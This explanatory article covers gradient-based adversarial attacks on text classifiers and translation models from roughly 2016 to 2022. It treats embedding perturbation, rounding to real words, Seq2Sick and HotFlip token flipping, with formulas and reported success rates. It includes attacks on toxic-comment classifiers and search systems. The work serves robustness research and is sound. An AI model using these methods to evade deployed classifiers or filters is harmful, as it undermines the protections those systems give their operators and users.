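# Perturbing word embeddings in adversarial research on text before large language models

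## Why can a sentence not be nudged the way an image can?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a change to a photograph too faint for a person to notice makes the model replace a correct label with an absurd one. From about 2016, researchers tried to build adversarial examples for models that process text, such as classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative. This was difficult because, while a pixel can be made slightly brighter, a word can only be left as it is or replaced with another word.

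Many researchers got around this by changing the numbers that represent words inside the model. A neural network cannot compute with words, so it converts each word into a list of real numbers, called an embedding, and those numbers can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. An embedding perturbation is a direct change to those numbers, whether or not the resulting list matches any word. Most of the work on such perturbations before large language models dates from 2016 to about 2022, and its methods differ mainly in how they deal with the fact that the altered numbers almost never match a real word.

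### Small changes to images

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces adversarial examples back at least to 2004, when two groups demonstrated them against linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) later coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images they had altered. For each image $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, they solved an optimisation problem to find the smallest change $r$ that made the network give $x + r$ a wrong label chosen by the attacker. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

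Random noise of that size has little effect, because the direction of the change is what matters. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to an image can mislead a model because their effects add up over many inputs. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the total. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so with weights of average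 magnitude 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the total rises by more than 10, although no pixel has changed visibly.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their attack uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The attack takes a single step:

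$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $y$ the correct label. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, this perturbation changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training the same type of network on both altered and clean images, called adversarial training, cut that figure to 17.9%.

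A single step treats the loss as a straight slope, and over any real distance the slope bends. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. To keep the result close to the original, PGD stays inside a norm ball, the set of all points within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original input. The ball's shape depends on the measure of distance. If distance means the largest change to any one pixel (the maximum norm), the ball is a cube; if it means ordinary straight-line distance (the Euclidean norm), the ball is round. One step of PGD under the maximum norm is

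$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $L$ is again the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection: if the step has left the ball, $\Pi$ returns the nearest point inside it. For the cube this just means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. A single step with $\alpha = \epsilon$, starting from the original image, is the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

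Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also wrote adversarial training as two nested problems. An attacker picks the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the trainer picks weights that make even this worst case small:

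$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Networks they trained this way kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks in their tests. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still consider robustness to such bounded changes largely unsolved and call it a "toy" problem.

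A stored image is discrete too, since an 8-bit pixel can take only 256 values, but the steps are so small that this hardly matters. An attacker can compute a perturbation in real numbers and then round each pixel to the nearest permitted value. This changes the pixel by at most half a step, or 1/510 of the range. The perturbation itself is typically allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the range, sixteen times as much.

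### From text to vectors

Text has no such fine grid. A text model starts with a program that cuts the input into tokens, the units the model reads. A token may be a character, a word or a piece of a word, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The most literal way to write a token as a vector is a one-hot vector, which has $V$ entries, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this row of numbers by its embedding matrix $E$, a table with one row for each token:

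$$e = xE$$

Because $x$ contains a single 1, the product is the matching row of $E$, which is the token's embedding. In practice, software looks up the row without multiplying anything. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used a vocabulary of 10,000 common words, plus one entry for all the rest, and 128 numbers per word. The rows in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) had 256 or 512 numbers. A model that reads characters needs far fewer rows, and they can be shorter. The news classifier attacked in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used 25 numbers per character.

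The embedding table feeds the rest of the network. In 2016 this was usually an LSTM, which processes tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward. A few years later it was usually a transformer, which processes all positions together. In both cases, the upper layers receive the embeddings (and, in a transformer, the positions), not the text itself. Every step from the embeddings to the loss is differentiable, so backpropagation gives a gradient for each embedding in a sentence, just as it does for each pixel in an image. An attacker can therefore run PGD on embeddings without changing the method.

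Papernot and colleagues pointed out that the preprocessing in image models is linear and differentiable, so a change to the network's input is easily converted into a change to the picture. The step from words to embeddings has no such inverse, because "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite". Their embedding table held about 10,000 points in a space of 128 dimensions, so nearly every small move away from one of them gives a point that matches no word.

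Working with one-hot vectors does not help because, as Miyato and colleagues observed, they allow no infinitesimal perturbation. Replacing one token turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new vectors is always $\sqrt{2}$, whether "good" becomes "excellent" or "awful". A norm ball with a smaller radius contains only the original text, while one with radius exactly $\sqrt{2}$ also contains every text that differs from the original in one token.

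Text lacks both a usable distance and a smooth path from one input to the next, and Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, treat these as separate difficulties. The missing distance may be harder to repair. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so a small norm ball can stand in for "looks the same to a person". Changing only a few words doesn't guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give the example of inserting "not", which can reverse a whole sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues make the same point with "this was a good movie", where swapping "good" for "bad" should change a sound classifier's answer. Distances between embeddings are continuous, but according to the survey by Zhang,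 Sheng and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, attacks that rely on them usually produce invalid or incomprehensible text unless the attacker adds further constraints.

Two texts can never be truly indistinguishable without being identical, as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the introduction to an open-source library of text attacks, points out. Researchers therefore had to settle for substitutes, and the introduction sorts attacks by which one they use. Some attacks aim for text that looks nearly the same, with a few characters changed, as in a typing error. Others aim for text that means the same, typically by replacing words with supposed synonyms. Neither approach is as reliable as a faint change to a photograph. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues,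 2022) notes that a spell-checker can catch many character edits. Replacing a word with a supposed synonym may also change the meaning of the text.

The usual measure for all of these attacks is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. TextAttack describes a run in which an LSTM correctly classified 157 of 200 film reviews (78.5%). An attack that edits characters then changed the model's answer on 128 of those 157, leaving 29 of 200 correct (14.5%). The drop in accuracy reflects changes in the model's answers, and it is meaningful only to the extent that the edits left the correct answers unchanged.

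### Who has access to the gradients

An attacker needs access to the model's weights to compute gradients, which security researchers call white-box access. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Researchers assume this much knowledge mainly to test a model against the worst case. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs but knows little or nothing else. Gray-box settings lie between these, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

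A black-box attacker can still use gradients by building adversarial examples on their own model and submitting them to the target model. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fool another, even one with different layers or training data. With text, this transfer works only for real tokens. Two separately trained models have different embedding matrices, so a vector that lies between the words of one has no particular meaning in the other.

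An attacker who perturbs embeddings needs to read the model's weights, as in an ordinary white-box attack, but also has to feed vectors into the model in place of tokens, which a person typing into a web form cannot do. Largely for this reason, researchers at the time tended not to regard embedding perturbations as a threat.

### A model with four words

A small model shows the difficulty. Suppose a review is one word from a vocabulary of four, and each word's embedding is two numbers, so every word is a point in the plane. The network above the embeddings computes a score by subtracting 0.5 from the first number. It classifies the review as positive if the score is above 0 and negative otherwise.

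| Word | Embedding | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 0) | 1.5 | positive |
| decent | (1, 1) | 0.5 | positive |
| dull | (-1, 1) | -1.5 | negative |
| awful | (-2, 0) | -2.5 | negative |

The embedding matrix consists of the four pairs in the second column. The one-hot vector for "decent" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and multiplying it by the matrix gives (1, 1).

Suppose an attacker uses PGD to turn the review "decent" negative, with a round norm ball of radius $\epsilon = 0.6$ and steps of length 0.4. The gradient of the score is (1, 0) everywhere, so each step moves left to lower the score and raise the loss. The first step leads to (0.6, 1), where the score is 0.1 and the label is still positive. The second would lead to (0.2, 1), which is 0.8 from the start and outside the ball, so the projection pulls it back to (0.4, 1), where the score is -0.1 and the label is negative.

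No word lies at (0.4, 1). The nearest neighbour of "decent" is "good", about 1.41 away, and "dull" is 2 away, so the ball contains no word except "decent". An attacker who can submit only text has to write "dull" or "awful" to get a negative label, which makes the review negative and the label correct. It is also unclear whether the negative label at (0.4, 1) is a mistake, because nobody can read a review that consists of that point, whereas a person can look at an altered photograph and confirm that it still shows a bus.

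Researchers responded in four ways. Papernot and colleagues used the gradient to decide where a vector should go, then replaced it with a real word. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the gradient to estimate how each possible token swap would change the loss, then made the best swap. Guo and colleagues let each position hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, adjusted the weights by gradient descent, and drew actual tokens at the end. Miyato and colleagues trained their classifier on the perturbed vectors without converting them back to text.

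## What happens when a perturbed embedding is rounded to a real word?

An attacker who has found a damaging change to a sentence's embeddings still has to turn the changed embeddings into text. The simplest method is rounding, which replaces each perturbed vector with a real token, usually the one whose embedding is nearest. When researchers tried this in 2018, small perturbations mostly rounded back to the original tokens, and perturbations large enough to change the tokens tended to damage the text.

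### Choosing a word by its direction

The first attack of this family, from 2016, did not round in quite this way. Papernot and colleagues never computed a perturbed vector, and instead looked for a real word in the direction that the gradient indicated. Their target was an LSTM that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They computed its Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the rate at which each output $f_j$ changes as each input number $x_i$ changes:

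$$J_f[i,j] = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

To differentiate through the LSTM's memory, they first unrolled the network into a chain with one copy for each word.

To make the model less sure of its current label $y$, each of the 128 numbers in a word's embedding should move against the sign of its derivative. The attack picks a word $x_i$ in the review and searches the dictionary $D$ for the word $z$ whose position fits these signs best:

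$$z = \arg\min_{z \in D} \big\| \mathrm{sign}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sign}(J_f[i,y]) \big\|$$

It then replaces $x_i$ with $z$ and checks the label. If the label hasn't changed, it moves on to another word. The published algorithm doesn't specify which word to pick.

The method compares only signs, so it can choose a distant word over a nearby one. The match is also rough, because 128 signs can form $2^{128}$ patterns and the dictionary held only about 10,000 words. If the signs were random, even the best word would match only about 85 of the Jacobian's 128 signs.

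Even with perturbations rounded to real words, Papernot and colleagues made the model misclassify all 2,000 reviews they attacked. They changed an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, or about one word in eight. The model had been trained on these reviews and classified all of them correctly before the attack, compared with 78.21% of reviews it had not seen, so the result is weak evidence of how hard new reviews would be to attack.

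In an example from Papernot and colleagues, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and the model's answer changed from negative to positive. A reader would still take this as a complaint, so the model is wrong, but nobody would write such a sentence. Papernot and colleagues observed that the attack works by inserting words with very positive connotations, and they left grammar to future work. They did not report checking whether readers still agreed with the original labels, and inserting nine very positive words into a short negative review could well lead some readers to take it as positive.

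### How much rounding removes

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, applied an attack designed for images to word embeddings, then rounded each perturbed vector to its nearest word. They measured accuracy before and after rounding, so their results show how much of the attack's effect remains.

Their classifiers were convolutional networks built on GloVe, a public set of embeddings with about 2.2 million words and 300 numbers per word. An exact search for the nearest word was almost impractical with so many words, so they used a fast approximate search. On unaltered text, the classifiers reached 87.87% accuracy on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and 98.54% on Reuters-2, a set of news stories on two topics. One attack was the single-step sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which raises or lowers each number by the same amount $\epsilon$.

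| Noise $\epsilon$ | IMDB, perturbed vectors | IMDB, rounded text | Reuters-2, perturbed vectors | Reuters-2, rounded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.13% | 67.70% | 1.46% | 96.80% |
| 0.30 | 12.13% | 40.74% | 1.46% | 91.10% |
| 0.35 | 12.13% | 19.90% | 1.46% | 79.28% |
| 0.40 | 12.13% | 13.34% | 1.46% | 64.95% |

The accuracy on perturbed vectors is the same at every noise level, and it equals 100% minus the accuracy on clean text. Both tasks have only two labels, so the attack seems to have reversed every answer the model gave, including the wrong ones, even at the lowest noise level. After rounding, the Reuters-2 classifier's accuracy returned to 96.80%, less than two points below its accuracy on clean text.

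The reason is geometric. Suppose the attack moves a word's vector by a distance $r$, and another word lies at a distance $d$ from the starting point. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the direction of the move and the direction of the other word. Comparing the two distances from the new position shows that the other word is nearer than the original one only if

$$r > \frac{d}{2\cos\theta}$$

To round to a different word, a perturbed embedding has to move more than half the distance to that word if it moves straight towards it, and nearly three times the distance if it moves at 80 degrees to that direction. Such angles are normal in 300 dimensions, where two random directions are usually within a few degrees of a right angle. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and words rarely lie in that direction.

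The model's answer, however, can change after very small shifts. A 400-word review is a list of 120,000 numbers, and tiny shifts in all of them add up, as they do across the pixels of an image. Rounding treats each word separately and cancels any shift that moves the word less than about halfway to a neighbour. Gong and colleagues called rounding "a very strong denoising process".

The same gap appears in the four-word model introduced earlier, where PGD changed the label of the review "decent" from positive to negative by moving its embedding from (1, 1) to (0.4, 1). The new point is 0.6 from "decent" and 1.4 from "dull", the next nearest word. It therefore rounds back to "decent", the label becomes positive again, and the attack fails.

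A longer move of 1.2 leads to (-0.2, 1), which is 1.2 from "decent" and only 0.8 from "dull". This point rounds to "dull", and the model correctly labels the review negative. The label changes once the vector has moved 0.5 to the left, but the nearest word changes only after 1.0. Between these two distances, the perturbed vector changes the label but still rounds to "decent". The sign-matching rule of Papernot and colleagues would also choose "dull", which lies exactly to the left of "decent".

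A vocabulary may contain a word that readers take as mild praise but the model classifies as criticism. Rounding a perturbed embedding to the nearest word finds such a word only by chance, because it selects words only by their distance from the perturbed embedding.

### What larger noise does to the text

With enough noise, the gap nearly closes. At $\epsilon = 0.40$ on IMDB, accuracy was 13.34% on the rounded text and 12.13% on the perturbed vectors. But the sign method moves every word that affects the output by the same distance, $\epsilon\sqrt{300}$, which is about 4.3 at the lowest noise level and 6.9 at the highest. As the noise grows, words that have little effect on the output start to change too.

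The attack changed 9.3% of the words in one film review, turning "but still gives you an eerie feeling" into "but not gives you considered unnerving feeling". It changed almost 20% of a Reuters story, where "agreed to a second extension" became "stated to single second extension".

Gong and colleagues got tidier results from two other image attacks. One moves each number in proportion to its gradient, so influential words move further. The other, DeepFool, looks for the shortest way across the boundary between two labels, then goes slightly past the boundary. An overshoot factor of 1.02 is typical for images, but Gong and colleagues used factors of 20 to 50 so that the change would survive rounding. Both attacks could change a label by replacing a single word. DeepFool replaced "cliché" with "TahitiNut" in one review. The gradient method changed the closing score of another from 4/10 to 7/10,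 which also changed the reviewer's verdict.

Gong and colleagues described their texts as high quality, but a later comparison was much less favourable. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tuned several attacks until each cut the accuracy of a classifier of short Yelp reviews from 96.8% to between 70% and 80%. They then compared the texts that fooled the classifier with the originals using BLEU, which scores word overlap from 0 to 100.

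| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sign method, then rounding | 72.7% | 2.7 |
| DeepFool, then rounding | 72.1% | 3.1 |
| Rounding, but inserting the new words one at a time | 75.3% | 41.2 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 |

TextFooler replaces words with close synonyms without using gradients. Both TextFooler and HotFlip, the token-swapping attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, kept most of the original text. Gong and colleagues' methods had to replace nearly all of it to do the same damage. Xu and colleagues described the results of the gradient methods as word salad.

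The middle row shows an attack that Tsai, Yang and Chen published in 2019. It rounds in the same way, but then swaps in the new words one by one, starting with the most vulnerable positions, and stops when the label changes. The higher score suggests that much of the damage came from accepting every word that rounding had changed. But the attack still often changed a review's meaning, as human judges saw the original sentiment in only 33% of the altered texts, compared with 86% of unaltered reviews. Xu and colleagues concluded that mapping perturbed embeddings directly back to words does not work for text.

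### Keeping the perturbation close to real words

If most directions lead nowhere, an attack can refuse to take them. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, allowed a word's vector to move only towards other words. For a word with embedding $w$ and a neighbour with embedding $w_k$, they defined a direction of length 1, and they built the perturbation $r$ as a weighted sum of such directions:

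$$d_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\|w_k - w\|_2}, \qquad r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k$$

The gradient sets the weights $\alpha_k$, so a large weight means that moving towards word $k$ raises the loss a lot. Computing the weights for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so they used only the ten nearest words. To turn the perturbation into text, they made only the replacement with the largest weight in the sentence.

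Their main aim was to train better classifiers while keeping the perturbations readable, and the restriction did little harm to accuracy. On IMDB, the error rate was 7.05% with ordinary training, 6.12% with the unrestricted perturbations of Miyato and colleagues, and 6.08% with perturbations restricted to directions toward real words. The restricted version also did better on three of the other text classification datasets, including a drop from 15.84% to 14.24% on short film reviews, but slightly worse on DBpedia, with 0.99% against 0.92%.

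Attacks that used restricted perturbations were easier to interpret than those that used unrestricted ones. In one review, replacing "this sorry movie" with "that sorry movie" switched the model's label from negative, which was correct, to positive. This edit is as close to imperceptible as a change to text can be. When Sato and colleagues looked for the word that best matched the direction of an unrestricted perturbation, they got "UNFORTUNETELY" as a replacement for "practise". They gave examples of successful attacks but no success rate.

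The same method also gave "worse" as a replacement for "better". Restricting the directions guarantees that each one leads to a word, but that word may mean the opposite of the original. In the four-word model, the direction from "decent" towards "dull" raises the loss most. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, also limited the number of changes. They projected each perturbation onto the directions of nearby words and discarded any below a threshold, so only a few words per text changed.

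### Rounding after every step

Rounding works even less well when the attacker wants a particular output. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacked LSTM models that summarise or translate sentences, trying to force chosen keywords into the output. When the vectors were optimised first and rounded only at the end, the attack failed on all 100 sentences tested. The optimised vectors were so far from any word that even the nearest one was a poor match.

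Cheng and colleagues therefore rounded after every gradient step, so that the next gradient always came from a real sentence. This is PGD with the vocabulary $W$ as the allowed region in place of a norm ball. They also added two penalties to the attack's loss $L$, which is low when the keywords appear in the output:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(X+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in W} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\|_2, \qquad x_i + \delta_i \in W$$

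Here $X$ is the list of the sentence's embeddings $x_i$, $\delta_i$ is the change to word $i$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty, known as group lasso, keeps most words unchanged. A more common penalty, on squared length, shrinks all the changes but leaves almost none at exactly zero, so nearly every word changes. With group lasso, the algorithm in practice shortens every $\delta_i$ by the same amount at each step, whatever its length, and sets it to zero if it is already shorter than that amount.

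The second penalty, which Cheng and colleagues called gradient regularisation, grows with the distance to the nearest real word. It is meant to keep the search out of regions without words.

They then removed the parts one at a time, using news sentences from the Gigaword collection that averaged about 30 words. The attack had to force two keywords into each summary.

| Version of the attack | Success rate | Words changed |
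|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.5% | 4.96 |
| Without gradient regularisation | 92.8% | 4.96 |
| Without group lasso | 91.4% | 16.53 |
| Without rounding at each step | about 0% | not given |

Rounding at each step made the attack possible, and group lasso kept the number of changed words small. Gradient regularisation mattered much less. On DUC2003, a second set of news sentences, the attack succeeded about as often without it (87.9%) as with it (87.6%). This may be because each step already ends on real words, where the penalty is zero. Success also depended on the number of keywords. With one keyword, the complete attack succeeded on 99.8% of the Gigaword sentences and changed about two words, but with three it succeeded on 43.0% and changed almost nine.

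Some of these attacks count as successes even though the model made no mistake. To force the German words "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a translation, the attack changed "A toddler is cooking with another person" into a sentence that begins "A dog is sit with another", which the model translated more or less correctly. A keyword attack succeeds whenever the keywords appear in the translation, and the easiest way to achieve that may be to put their English equivalents in the input.

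Other examples do point to a weakness in the models. Cheng and colleagues also ran an attack that aimed only to change every word of the summary. It succeeded on 86.0% of the Gigaword sentences, replacing 2.17 input words on average. In one case, replacing "Asia" with "lynn" in a long sentence about a prime minister changed the whole summary. Even so, they concluded that these models were harder to attack than image classifiers, partly because people can easily see a changed word.

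### Letting a language model choose the words

If the embedding is rounded after every step, any step too short to reach a new word is lost, because rounding returns the embedding to the old word. In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (2023, first released in 2021), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues instead continued from the unrounded vector, so that short steps could add up. They rounded only to get a candidate text to try out.

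Yuan and colleagues also replaced the nearest-word rule. Their attack works on BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. The last part of BERT, the masked language model head, turns an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The attack passes the perturbed embeddings through several of BERT's layers, then uses this head to pick the most likely tokens. By that stage each vector also reflects the words around it, so the chosen token is more likely to fit the sentence.

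The attacker needs gradients only from their own copy of BERT. Whenever the decoded text is new and more similar to the original than earlier candidates, the attack submits it to the target model, which needs to return only its label. To keep the text close to the original, Yuan and colleagues added a loss term that rewards accurate reconstruction of the input. They also used a dictionary to reject antonyms. Words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, so they tend to have similar embeddings, which helps explain why a perturbation can so easily turn "better" into "worse".

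This attack changed BERT's answer on 97.0% of 1,000 film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly. TextFooler succeeded on 85.4%, even though it had access to the target's confidence scores. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise of similar size, the attack still succeeded on 47.5%. The gradient therefore roughly doubled the success rate, but a good part of the attack's success came from repeated decoding and testing. Removing the reconstruction term raised the success rate to 100% but lowered similarity to the original from 0.92 to 0.79.

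Yuan and colleagues then asked three people to label original and altered sentences. The judges agreed with the original label on 92% of the unaltered sentences but only 68% of the altered ones, so some of the attack's successes were probably cases where the model labeled the changed sentence correctly. The altered sentences scored 3.52 out of 5 for grammar and fluency, compared with 4.63 for the originals. For BERT-Attack, a rival attack that also takes its replacements from a language model, the judges agreed with the original label on only 48% of the altered sentences.

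None of these repairs made perturbing and rounding the standard way to test a text model. *TextGrad* (2022), which proposes its own gradient attack, describes gradient attacks as less popular than the mainstream attacks, which query the model repeatedly. Some methods that optimise prompts for large language models later used rounding again.

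## How can a gradient choose which token to swap?

Rounding picks a word by its distance from a perturbed vector, which is a poor guide to how that word will affect the model. HotFlip, the attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues released in 2017, instead uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would rise if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one, then makes the swap with the highest estimate. The input stays real text throughout, so it needs no rounding.

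### A swap as a direction

An attacker replaces token $a$ with token $b$ by adding a vector $v$ to the one-hot vector at that position, where $v$ has -1 in place $a$, +1 in place $b$ and 0 elsewhere. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this swap a flip.

The network can compute a loss for any list of numbers, so the loss has a slope in the direction of $v$, even though there is no text between the two ends. If that slope stayed the same all the way, the flip would change the loss $L$ by

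$$L(x+v) - L(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x L \cdot v \;=\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

This is a first-order estimate, because it uses the slope of the loss and ignores how the slope changes. It takes little compute. One run of the model (a forward pass) gives the loss, and one round of backpropagation (a backward pass) gives all the derivatives needed to estimate the effect of every possible flip at every position.

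The estimate can also be written in terms of embeddings. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the embeddings of the two tokens, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the current embedding. Raising entry $b$ of the one-hot vector by a small amount adds that amount of $e_b$ to the embedding, so by the chain rule the derivative for $b$ is $e_b \cdot g$. Subtracting the derivative for $a$ gives

$$\nabla_x L \cdot v \;=\; e_b \cdot g - e_a \cdot g \;=\; (e_b - e_a)\cdot g$$

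The attacker therefore needs only the embedding table and the embedding gradient that PGD would follow. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) used this form to attack translation systems. They pointed out that scoring every word at every position takes one matrix multiplication, which requires no more computation than the step in which the model scores its vocabulary.

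The formula also shows how flipping differs from rounding. Suppose an attacker moves the embedding a distance $r$ along the gradient, with $g$ scaled to length 1, and then rounds to the nearest token. Expanding the squared distance shows that rounding selects the token $b$ with the highest value of

$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g \;-\; \frac{\|e_b - e_a\|^2}{2r}$$

The left-hand term is HotFlip's estimate, and the right-hand term is a penalty for distance from the original token. For small $r$ the penalty dominates, which is why small perturbations round back to the original token. HotFlip has no such penalty. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried both methods for their own attack and found that HotFlip's first-order estimate converged faster than stepping and rounding.

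### When the estimate is wrong

In the four-word model, the score is the first number of the embedding minus 0.5, so its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. The difference from "decent", at (1, 1), to "good" is (1, -1), to "dull" is (-2, 0) and to "awful" is (-3, -1). The dot product of each difference with the gradient gives estimated changes in the score of +1, -2 and -3. An attacker who wants a negative label would choose "awful". These estimates are exact because the score is linear.

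Now suppose the network adds a curved term to the score, ½(x − 1)², where x is the first number. This term is flat at "decent", where x is 1, so the gradient there is still (1, 0). It therefore gives the same estimates as before, even though the true changes in score are different.

| Replacement for "decent" | Estimated change | True change, linear score | True change, curved score |
|---|---|---|---|
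| good | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| dull | -2 | -2 | 0 |
| awful | -3 | -3 | +1.5 |

The swap with the most promising estimate now raises the score from 0.5 to 2, making the model more certain that the review is positive. The attacker would discover this by running the model once on the new text. The error grows with the square of the distance along the first coordinate, from 0.5 for "good" to 4.5 for "awful". HotFlip tends to favour distant tokens, because a long difference vector can produce a large estimate, but the estimate is least reliable for those tokens.

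In real models the estimate is useful but rough. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) made the flip with the highest predicted rise in loss in every word of a set of German sentences, then compared the predicted and actual rises. The rank correlation across sentences was 0.61, where 1 would mean both gave the same order. Picking the single best swap is harder. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) attacked search systems that compare texts by their vectors, and found that the gradient's top choice was the best swap 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time.

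Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found a similar pattern when they searched for prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They sampled swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens. High-ranked tokens were hardly more likely to help than low-ranked ones, but when they did help, they often helped a lot. The gradient's estimate also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

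A model's owner can deliberately make the estimate worse. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a way to alter a model so that its gradients point to unimportant words. HotFlip needed one flip to change the original model's answer on 31.7% of film-review sentences. Against the altered model, it needed two flips on a similar share (31.4%).

### Insertions, deletions and longer edits

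Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked models that read characters. These models store each word in a fixed number of slots and fill the unused slots with a padding symbol, so the attack can insert or delete a character through a series of flips. To turn "past" into "pas!t", it flips "t" to "!" and the padding after it to "t". Deletion works the same way, so "actor" becomes "actr" when the attack flips "o" to "r" and the final "r" to padding.

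The estimate for a chain is the sum of the estimates for its flips. A chain of $N$ flips has $2N$ entries of +1 or -1, so its vector has length $\sqrt{2N}$. Ebrahimi and colleagues divided the sum by this length so that long chains would not score higher merely because they contain more flips. In their translation study, they found that this scaling made little difference.

One edit is often not enough, and after each edit the gradient has to be computed again from the new text. A greedy search always makes the edit with the highest estimate. A beam search keeps the $b$ best sequences of edits found so far, extends each of them, and again keeps the best $b$. HotFlip scores a sequence of edits $c_1, c_2, c_3$ by adding up the estimates, each taken at the text that the earlier edits produced:

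$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{\partial L(x_0)}{\partial c_1} + \frac{\partial L(x_1)}{\partial c_2} + \frac{\partial L(x_2)}{\partial c_3}$$

With $r$ edits, this takes about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying every flip would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. For instance, a text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 96 allows 19,000 flips. For 20 edits with a beam of 10, HotFlip needs about 200 passes in each direction, while an exhaustive search needs about 3.8 million forward passes.

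Adding up estimates also adds up their errors. For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results by ranking each sequence by its true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit only. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) went further in *White-to-Black*, which attacked a classifier of toxic comments. They used the gradient to discard most flips and then ran the model on many of the rest. Their version needed an average of 3.2 flips to change the classifier's answer, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten, but each attack took nearly three times as long. Greedy HotFlip needed 13.8 flips, still far fewer than the 56 needed when flips were chosen at random.

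### What a few characters can do

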